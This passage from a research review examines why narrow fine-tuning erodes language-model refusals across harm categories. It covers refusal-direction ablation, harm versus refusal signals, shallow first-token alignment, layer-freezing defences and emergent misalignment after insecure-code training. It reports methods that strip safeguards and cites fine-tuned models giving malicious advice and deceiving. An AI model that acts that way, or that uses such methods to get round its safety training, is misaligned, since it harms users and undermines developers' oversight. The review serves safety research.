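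The search did not link any direction to a particular harm category. The model might use different directions for fraud and malware, or it might use all of them for every category. In the second case, the effects of narrow training could still spread widely even though refusal has several independent parts, so we can't determine from the number of directions whether the categories share a signal.

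### What remains after subtracting the shared harm signal

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, studied what sets harm categories apart. For each of 11 categories, they wrote 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests similar in topic and form, such as a plan for secretly growing cannabis and the same plan for tomatoes. They used these pairs to compute a direction for each category, and the close matching keeps most of the topic out of it. They also computed a general harm direction from pairs covering all 11 categories.

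They then subtracted from each category's direction the part that lay along the general direction. If the general direction were due north and the fraud direction pointed 5 units north and 2 units east, the remainder would be 2 units east. If the general signal accounted for everything, adding this remainder to a harmless request should not have changed how harmful it seemed to the model.

Park and colleagues asked Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B whether various harmless requests could cause harm, and added the remainders while the models processed those requests. The remainders for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence made the models answer "yes" much more often. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violations had smaller effects, and the rest had little or none. The order of the categories by effect size was nearly the same in all three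 models (rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97).

The remainders could also trigger refusals of harmless requests, but the models differed more here. In Qwen, the hate remainder raised the share of requests judged harmful by 61 percentage points, yet the model refused only 1% of requests. The illegal-activity remainder raised that share by just 5 points, and the model refused 7%.

Most of the remainders also strengthened the general harm signal in later layers, even though they contained none of it when the researchers added them. Specific signals may therefore feed into the shared one. If they do, a change to the later, shared stage could affect many categories at once, even if the model first detects each kind of harm in its own way.

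Park and colleagues added these remainders to harmless requests but did not remove them from harmful ones. Their results therefore show that category-specific signals can affect a model's behavior, but not how much ordinary refusals depend on them.

### Models where removing one direction isn't enough

The single-direction account also works better for some models than for others. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, removed one direction from each of three models and measured how often they refused harmful requests:

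| Model | Refusal before | Refusal after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 57.5% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 47.5% |

The Llama result may partly reflect the method, because Wang and colleagues suppressed refusals in the same model with a single direction when they intervened at more layers.

Removing the refusal direction worked less well on GPT-OSS-20B, where it ended only 4% of refusals while keeping the text coherent. Removing another version of the direction ended 88% of them, but only because the model's output became nonsense.

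Researchers have found no single direction that controls refusal in GPT-OSS-20B, yet it changed more than any other model in the one-prompt experiment, and its refusals evidently collapsed across harm categories. This result is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the shared-direction explanation.

The categories could still all share a more distributed mechanism. For example, GPT-OSS-20B writes out its reasoning before it answers, and that reasoning affects whether it refuses. When Reblitz-Richardson began the reasoning with text that treated a harmless request as suspect, the model refused in all seven cases tested. Training on one prompt might change how the model reasons about any doubtful request, with no single direction responsible. This is speculative, and a better search might still find a direction that works.

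### A shared core with category-specific parts

Most of the evidence fits a model in which harm categories share a large part of their refusal mechanism and some also have signals of their own. The shared part need not be exactly one direction. We can add a category's own signal to the toy formula:

refusal score = *a* × (shared signal) + (category's own signal) − *b*

Suppose category B also has its own 2-point signal. Its score before training is then 2 × 3 + 2 − 3 = 5. When training on category A cuts *a* to 0.5, B's score falls to 0.5 × 3 + 2 − 3 = 0.5, which is just high enough for the model to keep refusing. Without its own signal, a category's score would fall below zero, as B's did in the earlier example.

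If this version is right, narrow training should weaken refusal in most categories, but least where the category's own signal is strong. The one-prompt results support this only loosely. GPT-OSS-20B kept more of its refusal behavior on sexual crimes and violations of personal privacy than on other categories, though it still lost some. Park and colleagues found a strong specific signal for adult content but only a weak one for privacy, and they studied different models with a different list of categories.

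None of these studies ran a proper test, which would measure each category's own signal in one model, train that model on a single category, and check whether refusal lasts longest in the categories whose own signals were strongest.

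## Does the model stop recognizing harm, or stop acting on it?

A model that no longer refuses a request for malware may have stopped recognizing the request as harmful, or it may still recognize the harm and comply anyway. The replies look the same in both cases, so researchers examine the model's activations or ask it how harmful a request is.

A model recognizes harm, in the limited sense used here, if its activations differ consistently between harmful and harmless requests, or if it calls the harmful ones harmful when asked.

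### Separate signals for harm and refusal

The usual way of computing a refusal direction can't separate harm from refusal, because it compares harmful requests that the model refuses with harmless requests that it answers. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) added the model's mistakes to the comparison: harmful requests that it answered and harmless requests that it refused.

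They read the activations at two places, the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt. These differ because chat software adds a few formatting tokens after the request to mark where the reply should begin. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model went on to answer looked like other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, they looked like harmless requests that the model answered. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern. So the activations at the end of the request mostly reflected whether it was harmful, while those at the end of the prompt mostly reflected whether the model would refuse.

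Each place gives its own direction, and in Llama 2 the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either one to a harmless request made the models refuse, so refusals alone can't show that the directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a request about baking a cake, the models normally answer "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

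The result for the refusal direction is less convincing, because "No" is also a way to refuse. Zhao and colleagues told a reader of their post about the paper that the direction seems to trigger words of refusal directly, which may be shallower than a real decision to decline. The harmfulness direction doesn't have this problem, since it led the model to refuse ordinary requests but answer "yes" here.

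Zhao and colleagues also report that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions had little effect on the harmfulness signal. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training, weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong. *HARC* (2026) found a similar separation in five model families.

### How much of its moral knowledge does a model use when it refuses?

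If recognizing harm and refusing are separate, refusal might depend on only part of what a model has learned about right and wrong. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in OLMo-3-7B with 42 pairs of closely matched requests, similar to asking for help embezzling an employer's money and asking for help keeping honest records of it.

Reblitz-Richardson took a set of directions that represent general moral content and swapped the part of the activations along them between the two requests in a pair. The experiment measured how far this moved the model's internal signals for refusal and for moral judgment, with 100% being the effect of swapping everything. Swapping three moral directions moved the judgment signal by 46% and the refusal signal by 27%. Swapping 16 moved the judgment signal by 66% but the refusal signal by only 24%. A single harm direction had already moved the refusal signal by 33%.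 In this model, refusal seems to depend on a narrow harm signal and not on most of the other moral content that affects judgment.

The evidence is thin, however. With 42 pairs, the uncertainty range for the gap between judgment and refusal includes zero, and in a related test OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of the most harmful requests. The results also differed for Llama-3.1-8B, where the moral directions moved refusal by 85% and judgment by 79%. Removing Llama's refusal direction lowered its accuracy on moral judgments from 75% to 60%, whereas OLMo's accuracy changed by only two points. A model can therefore stop refusing while its moral judgment stays intact, but in some models the two are partly linked.

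### Lower harm ratings after training on one prompt

Russinovich and colleagues looked for similar changes in the models they had trained on the fake-news prompt. They asked Gemma-3-12B to rate 100 SORRY-Bench requests from 0 (completely harmless) to 9 (extremely harmful), before and after training. For each request, they averaged the ten possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. The mean across requests fell from 7.97 to 5.96. Ratings fell for 93% of the requests and rose for 3%, with no obvious difference between harm categories.

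Russinovich and colleagues suggest that the training changed a notion of harmfulness that the categories share. This may be right, but the model's ratings are also replies, and the training had changed how it replies. It might have become less likely to write anything disapproving, even if its activations still encode harmfulness. The weighted averages also hide how probability is spread across the ratings. A model that gave a request an 8 with 70% probability and a 1 with 30% would score 5.9, almost the same as a model that gave it a 6 with 100% probability.

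All 100 requests also came from a list of harmful ones, so we don't know whether ratings of harmless requests fell too. If they also fell by about two points, the model would still tell harmful and harmless requests apart as well as before.

Russinovich and colleagues used Gemma-2-9B's activations on 62 harmful and 100 harmless requests to compute a refusal subspace, a set of four directions that together separate the two kinds of request. They did this for the original model and for the fine-tuned one. The two subspaces were on average 29.2 degrees apart, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 90 (nothing in common).

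They then removed or swapped these subspaces and counted refusals of 42 new harmful requests. The 100% starting rate implies that they did this in the original model:

| Change to the activations | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Remove the fine-tuned model's subspace | 61.9% |
| Remove the original subspace and add the fine-tuned model's | 47.6% |
| Remove the original subspace | 28.6% |

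Removing the original subspace reduced refusals the most, to 12. Adding the fine-tuned model's subspace in its place raised the count to 20. The two subspaces therefore share some of what refusal depends on, but one can't fully replace the other.

These tests don't show that the rotation caused the loss of refusal. Testing that would require rotating the subspace back in the fine-tuned model and checking whether refusals returned. An angle of 29 degrees is also hard to interpret without knowing how much a harmless fine-tune, or just a new sample of prompts, would rotate the subspace. When Joad and colleagues re-estimated single refusal directions in the same model, the cosines were usually at least 0.95, which corresponds to angles of at most about 18 degrees. Sampling noise could therefore account for part of the 29 degrees.

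### The ranking survives, but the threshold often fails

Lee and colleagues found that most of the distinction between harmful and harmless requests survives fine-tuning. They fine-tuned six open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on up to 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. After 100 examples, the models refused at most 6% of harmful test requests, down from more than 90%.

Lee and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, on each original model's activations, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned models. Given a random harmful prompt and a random harmless one, the probe still scored the harmful one higher 75% to 99.5% of the time, depending on the model, the layer and the training run. In 67 of 72 such tests, it ranked prompts better than a classifier that used only the prompts' words.

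A probe also needs a threshold, the score above which it labels a prompt harmful, and the original threshold often failed. In 49 of the 72 tests, the probe labeled at most 60% of prompts correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Suppose harmful prompts originally scored about 6 and harmless ones about 2, with the threshold at 4. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 3, the harmful prompts still score higher (3 against −1), but both groups fall below the threshold, so the probe labels every prompt harmless.

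Lee and colleagues reset the probe's threshold using only the scores of harmless prompts. On new prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the probe's average accuracy from 60% to 71%, but it did not bring back refusals.

The surviving distinction between harmful and harmless requests protects people only if something acts on it. Pretrained models make nearly the same distinction and still answer many harmful requests, and most of what survives fine-tuning probably comes from pretraining. Zhao and colleagues built a filter that blocks requests according to the model's own harmfulness signal. With Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of harmful requests that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. But anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave out such a filter.

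### Where does refusal come back?

To find out where refusal breaks down, Lee and colleagues ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same text. At one layer, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's for every token of the prompt and reply. The fine-tuned model's later layers then finished the computation.

In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, replacing the activations at layer 12 left the refusal rate at 5% or less. Replacing them at layer 15 raised it to between 77% and 91%, and replacing them at layer 18 brought it nearly back to the original level. Using activations from an unrelated harmless prompt had almost no effect. The other five models showed a similar jump, at different depths. Fine-tuning had changed the later layers too, but they could still produce a refusal when they received intact activations.

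The experiment doesn't show what was missing from the fine-tuned model's own activations. By layer 15, the original activations may carry a decision to refuse as well as information about harm, in which case the replacement would supply both. Lee and colleagues also tried restoring only the refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B, but this brought back few refusals. Fine-tuning seems to have disrupted more than one direction, at least in that model.

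### Can developers protect those layers?

If refusal returns at a certain depth, a developer might try to protect the model by freezing the layers up to that depth, so that fine-tuning can change only the layers above. Lee and colleagues tested this by repeating the harmful training with those layers frozen. The table gives the share of harmful requests the models refused, as a range over three training runs.

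| Model | Few harmful examples, no layers frozen | Few harmful examples, layers frozen | 100 harmful examples, layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (few = 5) | 0–5% | 91–96% | 0–1% |
| OLMo-2-7B (few = 25) | 10–18% | 95–98% | 0–2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B (few = 25) | 0–2% | 33–60% | 0% |
| Tulu-3-8B (few = 25) | 1–5% | 21–52% | 0–3% |

With few training examples, freezing preserved nearly all refusals in two models and some in two others. The choice of layers mattered, since freezing the same number of layers at the other end of Llama preserved only 16% to 24% of refusals. The results with few examples were uninformative for the remaining two models, because one kept refusing even without freezing, and in the other, freezing the wrong layers worked about as well.

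With 100 examples, freezing failed in all six models. In Llama, the protection held at ten examples but had failed by 25. Lee and colleagues then repeated the replacement experiment on the Llama model with frozen layers. Refusal returned only at layers 27 and 28, well above the frozen layers, so the fine-tune had disrupted refusal somewhere else.

Finding a layer where refusal can be restored doesn't tell a developer which layers to defend, because training could still disrupt refusal at a later layer. An earlier defense that froze a band of middle layers had the same weakness. Its developers had tested it on ordinary instructions and on data with hidden triggers. When Lee and colleagues tried it against 100 plainly harmful examples, four models refused at most 19% of requests.

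Freezing could still help a company whose training data accidentally contains a few harmful examples. When 5% of the examples were harmful, the protected Llama model refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests and still learned its task. When 15% were harmful, it refused only 8% to 14% of harmful requests.

The refusal counts also understate the effect of freezing because they rely on standard refusal phrases. In the six models with frozen layers, 30% of replies contained neither a standard refusal phrase nor anything a safety classifier rated unsafe, compared with 7% without freezing. Two-thirds of these replies contained a legal or ethical warning. For example, when asked for a program to steal a company's data, one model repeated the request and added that it "is highly illegal and unethical". A human reader would probably call that a refusal, and the warning suggests that the model still recognized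 the harm even though it no longer declined in its usual way.

### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the 330 harmful requests from the ten-example experiment. If refusals in every category of harm depend heavily on the same opening words, training that makes those words less likely could weaken all of those refusals.

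The opening of a reply matters because a model generates each token to fit the ones before it, and "I cannot" rarely comes before a set of instructions. Qi and colleagues showed this with pretrained models that had no safety training. Llama-2-7B produced harmful output for 68.6% of requests, but for only 2.1% when the researchers began its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. So a developer could make a model look safe by changing little more than the first words of its replies.

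To test whether safety training mainly affects the start of a reply, researchers compared chat models with their pretrained versions at each token position in a set of harmful answers. The next-token probabilities differed much more at the first few tokens than later on. Training puts little pressure on later tokens. People who write example replies don't start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal produces few harmful openings for a grader to penalize.

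Refusal is fragile when it depends mostly on how the reply begins. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of opening its reply with "Sure" and, once it has done so, a 90% chance of continuing with a harmful answer. The chance of getting a harmful answer this way is 0.001 × 0.9, or 0.09%. If fine-tuning raises the chance of "Sure" to 90% and changes nothing else, that chance rises to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

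Roughly speaking, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples changed the probabilities of the examples' opening tokens most, because those probabilities had started very low. The rate of harmful output rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after only six weight updates.

The best evidence for this account is an experiment in which Qi and colleagues limited how far training could move the probabilities of the first five output tokens and constrained the rest much less. The same kind of harmful examples then raised the rate of harmful output to only 4.6% in Llama, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. In Gemma, the rates were 1.9% and 81.6%.

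However, refusal could still fail on only some topics despite the shared opening. A model picks its first word after reading the request, so it could learn a new opening for fake news and keep "I cannot" for malware. Like the shared refusal signal, the shared opening explains only why a broad change is possible.

Tian et al. (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on harmful data and tested it on 110 harmful requests. For 32 of these, the model had at least a 90% probability of starting with a refusal, yet 22 of the 32 replies went on to harmful content. Fine-tuning must therefore have changed later parts of the reply, not only the opening.

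Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to return to a refusal after a harmful beginning. This training cut harmful output from 42% to 3% when they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer. Harmful fine-tuning also did less damage in several cases, but it could still break the model. This suggests that shallow safety training isn't the whole problem.

Safety training also varies in how shallow it is. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that, in three models, a common method of safety training made harmful tokens less likely even 20 to 100 tokens into a reply. Training in stages made this effect 2.7 times as strong.

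### How the findings fit together

Most of these results fit a model that still ranks harmful requests above harmless ones but no longer rates them as harmful enough to refuse. If fine-tuning lowers the harm signal for all requests, the ranking stays the same, but the ratings fall and the old threshold no longer separates harmful requests from harmless ones. That would explain both the lower ratings in Gemma-3-12B and the probe failures in Lee and colleagues' six models. This is still a guess because the studies used different models and training. Russinovich and colleagues rewarded harmful content directly, which might change a model's assessment of harm more than training it to copy example answers does.

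The studies also seem to disagree about how much the harm signal changes. Zhao and colleagues found it barely moved, while Lee and colleagues' thresholds failed badly. This may be because they measured activations at different tokens. Lee and colleagues' probe used the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations mostly reflect whether the model is about to refuse. When a model stops refusing, harmful prompts should look more like harmless ones at that token, even if the harm signal at the end of the request is unchanged.

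A model's recognition of harm can grow stronger while it complies. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) interrupted harmful answers partway through with the tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn, and read the activations at those tokens. The further a harmful answer had gone, the more clearly the activations distinguished it from a harmless one.

The evidence that models stop acting on harm is stronger than the evidence that they stop recognizing it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a change in refusal could explain the spread across topics. In their experiments, harmfulness directions varied between categories, while refusal directions were more consistent, so fine-tuning that targets refusal would affect every category at once. But Park and colleagues found a general harm signal alongside the category-specific ones, and weakening that signal could have broad effects too. The drop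 in Gemma-3-12B's ratings across categories might be an example, so it is too early to rule out that training on a single prompt changes how models recognize harm.

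## Is losing refusal the same as emergent misalignment?

Narrow training can also cause emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow harmful task gives harmful or malicious answers to unrelated questions. This differs from losing refusal because the user hasn't asked for anything harmful. For example, a model that has lost refusal might write a phishing email when asked, while an emergently misaligned model might suggest something deadly to a user who mentions being bored.

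Much of the research on why narrow training has broad effects is about emergent misalignment. Before using this research to explain the loss of refusal, we need to know how closely that loss is related to emergent misalignment.

### The insecure-code experiment

Betley, Tan and colleagues reported the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and published a version in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied insecure code without saying so. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to make a quick buck. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), some answers told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to get quick cash, or called for the eradication of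 humanity.

The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions that the original team had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original team chose the eight after seeing the results, because those questions showed interesting behavior. The 6% figure is therefore a better guide to how often such a model misbehaves, though it also depends on the questions.

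The most informative part of the experiment is a control in which users asked for the same insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security course. The effect largely disappeared when models were fine-tuned on these conversations instead, so learning to write flawed code can't by itself explain the malicious answers. The implied intent differed, because the assistant in the control was helping users who wanted flawed code rather than betraying users by slipping it to them.

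The educational control hasn't worked in every experiment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on either plain insecure code or the educational version and collected 400 answers from each model. The models trained on plain insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version 4.5% to 8.0%. Both rates are low, so the effect may be too weak in this model for the comparison to be informative.

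### How often does it happen?

The basic result replicates in GPT-4o, but its strength varies. Schreiber and Goldstein found misaligned answers to the eight questions 7.5% of the time after training on insecure code and 0.2% of the time after training on secure code. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, scored average alignment from 0 to 100 on the same questions. After insecure-code training, GPT-4o fell from 93 to 68 and GPT-4.1 from 93 to 42, while the versions trained on secure code scored 94 or above. Two large Qwen models also fell sharply, although secure code lowered their scores somewhat too.

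Insecure code causes emergent misalignment much less reliably in open models. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on it and found the effect in both training runs for only two, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, each with more than 200 billion parameters. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on insecure code, and the average rate of misaligned answers to the original eight questions was 0.00.

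Training on bad advice has a stronger effect than training on code. All 12 of Schreiber and Goldstein's models became more misaligned after training on reckless medical advice. This is less surprising because several of the test categories concern harm and safety, which are much closer to bad medical advice than to code.

Loss of refusal follows a different pattern. The one-prompt training weakened refusal in every model tested, though all of them were fairly small. The training methods differed too much for a direct comparison, but a model's resistance to the insecure-code effect is a poor guide to how well its refusals will withstand training.

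### Malicious models that still refuse

Betley and colleagues compared their insecure-code model with models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. According to yongzx's blog post *"Emergent misalignment" vs "Jailbroken models"*, 98% of the compliance-trained models' training examples were benign and 2% showed the model fulfilling a harmful request. The insecure-code model behaved worse overall on tests that included deception and unethical choices in a text game, but it was more likely than the compliance-trained models to refuse harmful requests.

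In Schreiber and Goldstein's replication, training GPT-4o on insecure code barely changed how often it refused harmful requests. The insecure-code model refused 98.1% of those in StrongREJECT, compared with 99.0% for both the original model and the secure-code version. However, its accuracy on a deception test fell to 27%, compared with 50% for the secure-code version.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) studied a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained on data without refusals and then rewarded for answering every query. This model still gave ordinary answers to most harmless questions. After further training on incorrect advice, for example about health or car maintenance, it became broadly misaligned, to a similar degree as the standard GPT-4o did after the same training.

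These models, all versions of GPT-4o, fill the four possible combinations:

| | Few malicious answers, or only in narrow areas | Malicious answers on many topics |
|---|---|---|
| **Refuses harmful requests** | Fine-tuned on secure code: refuses 99.0%; 0.2% of answers misaligned | Fine-tuned on insecure code: refuses 98.1%; 7.5% of answers misaligned |
| **Trained to answer everything** | Helpful-only: 7% misalignment score, from a few narrow areas | Helpful-only, then fine-tuned on bad advice: broadly misaligned |

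The 7% and 7.5% aren't comparable, because Wang and colleagues used 44 questions and a stricter definition of misalignment, and the helpful-only model's failures were concentrated in a few areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. Those failures still matter because the researchers suspect that training the model to be purely helpful caused them. If so, removing refusal may do some harm to the rest of a model's behavior.

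The helpful-only model also never refused in the first place. It shows that a model can lack refusals without being generally malicious, but not that every way of removing refusal produces such a model. The compliance-trained models are closer to the ones in the one-prompt experiment, since they started out refusing and then learned to comply. We can't tell from the one-prompt models' answers to harmful requests whether they would volunteer anything malicious.

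Loss of refusal and emergent misalignment can also occur together. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned Ministral-3-14B on 13 datasets of bad advice, insecure code and similar material. On average, this made dangerous answers to harmful requests, deception and discriminatory answers much more common. Part of the change may come from general damage to the model, since its scores on tests of ability also fell by nearly seven points.

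### Is emergent misalignment just lost safety training?

Some researchers think that fine-tuning on insecure code merely undoes earlier safety training. If so, emergent misalignment and lost refusal could both result from losing that training.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the pretrained model, the chat model built from it, and the chat model after insecure-code training. Each was tested on a malicious answer to a question about the model's one wish. The pretrained and insecure-code versions gave this answer similar probabilities, while the chat model gave it a much lower one. On this account, the tendency toward malicious answers existed before safety training, and insecure-code training brought it back.

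Giordani also found that insecure code and its educational version seemed to push the weights in unrelated or even opposite directions, but the analysis first subtracted the average push, which can exaggerate a small difference. Suppose the two datasets push two weights by (10, 1) and (10, −1). These are nearly the same direction, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are opposites. Nadaf's results suggest that the subtraction may have exaggerated a small difference here too. In Qwen2.5-14B, the first training step on insecure code moved the model toward misaligned answers only about 7% more than the first step on the educational version.

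The Alignment Forum post *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* makes a similar argument about GPT-4o. After insecure-code training, the model's answers to questions about religion and to a request to act drunk read more like a person's, and sometimes it gave no answer. The post concludes that fine-tuning had made the model more like a plain text predictor again. One of the original researchers replied that all their fine-tuned models had become less coherent, including those trained on secure code, and that the post should have compared the insecure-code model with those controls. The post itself acknowledges that training on secure code reduced coherence without causing misalignment.

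A model that had fully reverted to its pretrained state should also refuse much less, as the pretrained models in *SafeEvo* did, but GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code still refused 98% of harmful requests. The helpful-only GPT-4o had no refusal training to undo, yet fine-tuning it on bad advice still made it malicious. Fine-tuning might instead erode some other part of training, such as the part that makes a chatbot polite and considerate. That erosion would be separate from losing refusal.

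### One name for two effects

Researchers and commentators sometimes use "emergent misalignment" for any broad loss of safety, including lost refusals. Domingues and colleagues carefully distinguish emergent misalignment from lost refusals, but their benchmark shows how easily the two can be confused. It measures eight behaviors on 3,202 test items. For four of the behaviors, including dangerous content and abusive content, a refusal counts as a good outcome, so a model can score as more misaligned simply because it refuses less.

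The benchmark measures how much of the possible increase in a behavior took place:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

Suppose a fine-tune raised the rate of harmful answers from 10% to 90% for dangerous content, abusive content and weapons of mass destruction, and changed nothing else. Each of the three shifts would be 0.8 / 0.9 ≈ 0.89, and the average over all eight behaviors would be about 0.33. A model that had only stopped refusing would therefore have a higher overall score than seven of the eight models tested.

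Gemma-3-12B shows the reverse: its overall score was 0.22, but its refusal rate rose by 2.5 percentage points. The shift was 0.59 for deception and only 0.08 for dangerous content. It would therefore be wrong to read the overall score as evidence that fine-tuning made this model refuse less.

Domingues and colleagues report each behavior and the refusal rate separately, so readers can distinguish a loss of refusal from other changes in behavior, which they can't do from a single misalignment score. Even on the original eight questions, which contain no plainly harmful requests, 68% of pairs of models with identical scores differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviors.

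### Are the effect and its reversal robust?

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, July 2026) questioned the evidence for emergent misalignment, especially the claim that developers can easily reverse it. Wang and colleagues had reported that about 120 examples of secure code were enough to lower the misalignment score of a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on insecure code to 0.1%.

Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on financial advice in three phases, either bad, good, then bad, or good, bad, then good. They used 6,000 questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. At several points during training, they asked the model the original eight questions 50 times each and had another model judge the answers.

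Training on bad advice produced misaligned answers, as in earlier work. Training on 40 examples of good advice then seemed to reverse the effect and prevent it from returning, since another round of bad advice in the bad–good–bad sequence did not bring it back.

But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. Bad and good medical advice gave similar results. An earlier study had linked the onset of misalignment to a sudden change in the trained weights, but Rao and colleagues found that this change didn't reliably coincide with changes in behavior.

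The results cast more doubt on the reversal of emergent misalignment than on the effect itself, though the title suggests that the effect may be an illusion. The model did become misaligned, and Rao and colleagues say they don't deny that the effect exists. They used one model and mainly one topic, so we can't assume that answer length explains GPT-4o's recovery in OpenAI's experiment, where the training data was code.

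Their choice of topic creates another problem, because one of the eight questions asks how to make a quick buck. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) excludes a finance-trained model's bad answers to that question, since they are close to what the model learned to give. A model that always answered that question badly and the other seven well would score 50 out of 400, or 12.5%, even if its bad answers had not spread to other topics.

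Experiments with better controls suggest that the effect is real. For 12 of their 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained models on the same prompts with good answers, and those models showed almost no increase in misalignment. They also left out test items on the same topic as the training data. However, the good and bad answers may still differ in length, so these controls don't fully settle Rao and colleagues' concern.

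Rao and colleagues also tested their models on StrongREJECT and saw no strong sign of misalignment there. They concluded that the training mostly affects answers to harmless questions and leaves responses to harmful ones largely unchanged. This agrees with the GPT-4o replication, which used a different model and different training data.

### What carries over to refusal?

Of the research on emergent misalignment, the experimental methods apply best to lost refusals. A study of lost refusals should also compare its model with one trained on the same prompts but with harmless answers of similar length, test on topics absent from training, and check for a general loss of ability. These controls would help distinguish the effect of the harmful content from the effects of retraining.

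The finding about intent needs to be tested separately for refusal. Researchers could repeat the one-prompt experiment but give the fake-news request a legitimate purpose, such as preparing material for a media-literacy class, and reward the same articles. If the model still refused requests for malware and fraud, that would suggest that the intent a request implies affects refusal too. If it stopped refusing them, that would favor the simpler explanation that any practice at producing such content weakens refusals.

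Explanations of emergent misalignment also need to be tested separately on loss of refusal. Evidence that a malicious persona produces malicious answers doesn't show that a merely compliant model has changed persona. We also can't assume that training favors a broad loss of refusal for the same reason that it favors broad malice. Findings about reversing emergent misalignment are even less secure, because answer length may have distorted some of the original results.

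Developers need to measure both refusal and emergent misalignment after fine-tuning. After GPT-4o was fine-tuned on insecure code, someone who tested it only with harmful requests would have seen its refusal rate drop by about one percentage point, and could easily have concluded that the model was still safe.

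## Does narrow training change the character the model plays?

According to the persona explanation, fine-tuning on bad answers in one field changes the character the model plays. People who give reckless medical advice are more likely than average to give reckless financial advice, and a model trained on a great deal of human writing has probably learned this. If the same activations represent the writer's character on every topic, training that makes the character more reckless in one field will affect the others too. On this view, a model trained to write fake news might stop refusing malware requests because it now plays someone who helps with anything.

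### Bad answers as evidence about the writer

*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) summarizes a version of this idea called the persona selection model. In this account, a language model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, and later training picks out and refines one of them, the assistant. Fine-tuning the model on insecure code then reinforces traits that make such code more likely, such as malice or sarcasm.

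Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of how quickly the model's character could change. Suppose the model starts with a 99% probability that the assistant is careful and 1% that it is reckless. Suppose also that a careful assistant gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time and a reckless one 80% of the time. After one dangerous answer, the weights are 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 for "reckless" and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for "careful", so the probability of "reckless" rises to 45%. After a second, it is 98%. Fine-tuning doesn't literally apply this rule, but a shift toward the reckless character would similarly make the training answers more probable.

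This would also explain why training on insecure code usually does less damage to a model's broader behavior when the code is written for a security course. A careful assistant would supply that code too, so it is weak evidence about the assistant's character.

Nadaf contrasts this inference account with an accumulation account, in which training strengthens whatever helps with the narrow task and some of those changes happen to affect unrelated behavior. If the inference account is right, the link between topics should exist before fine-tuning, and spreading the same amount of bad data over more topics should make the effect stronger, because a writer who is reckless about four subjects is probably reckless in general.

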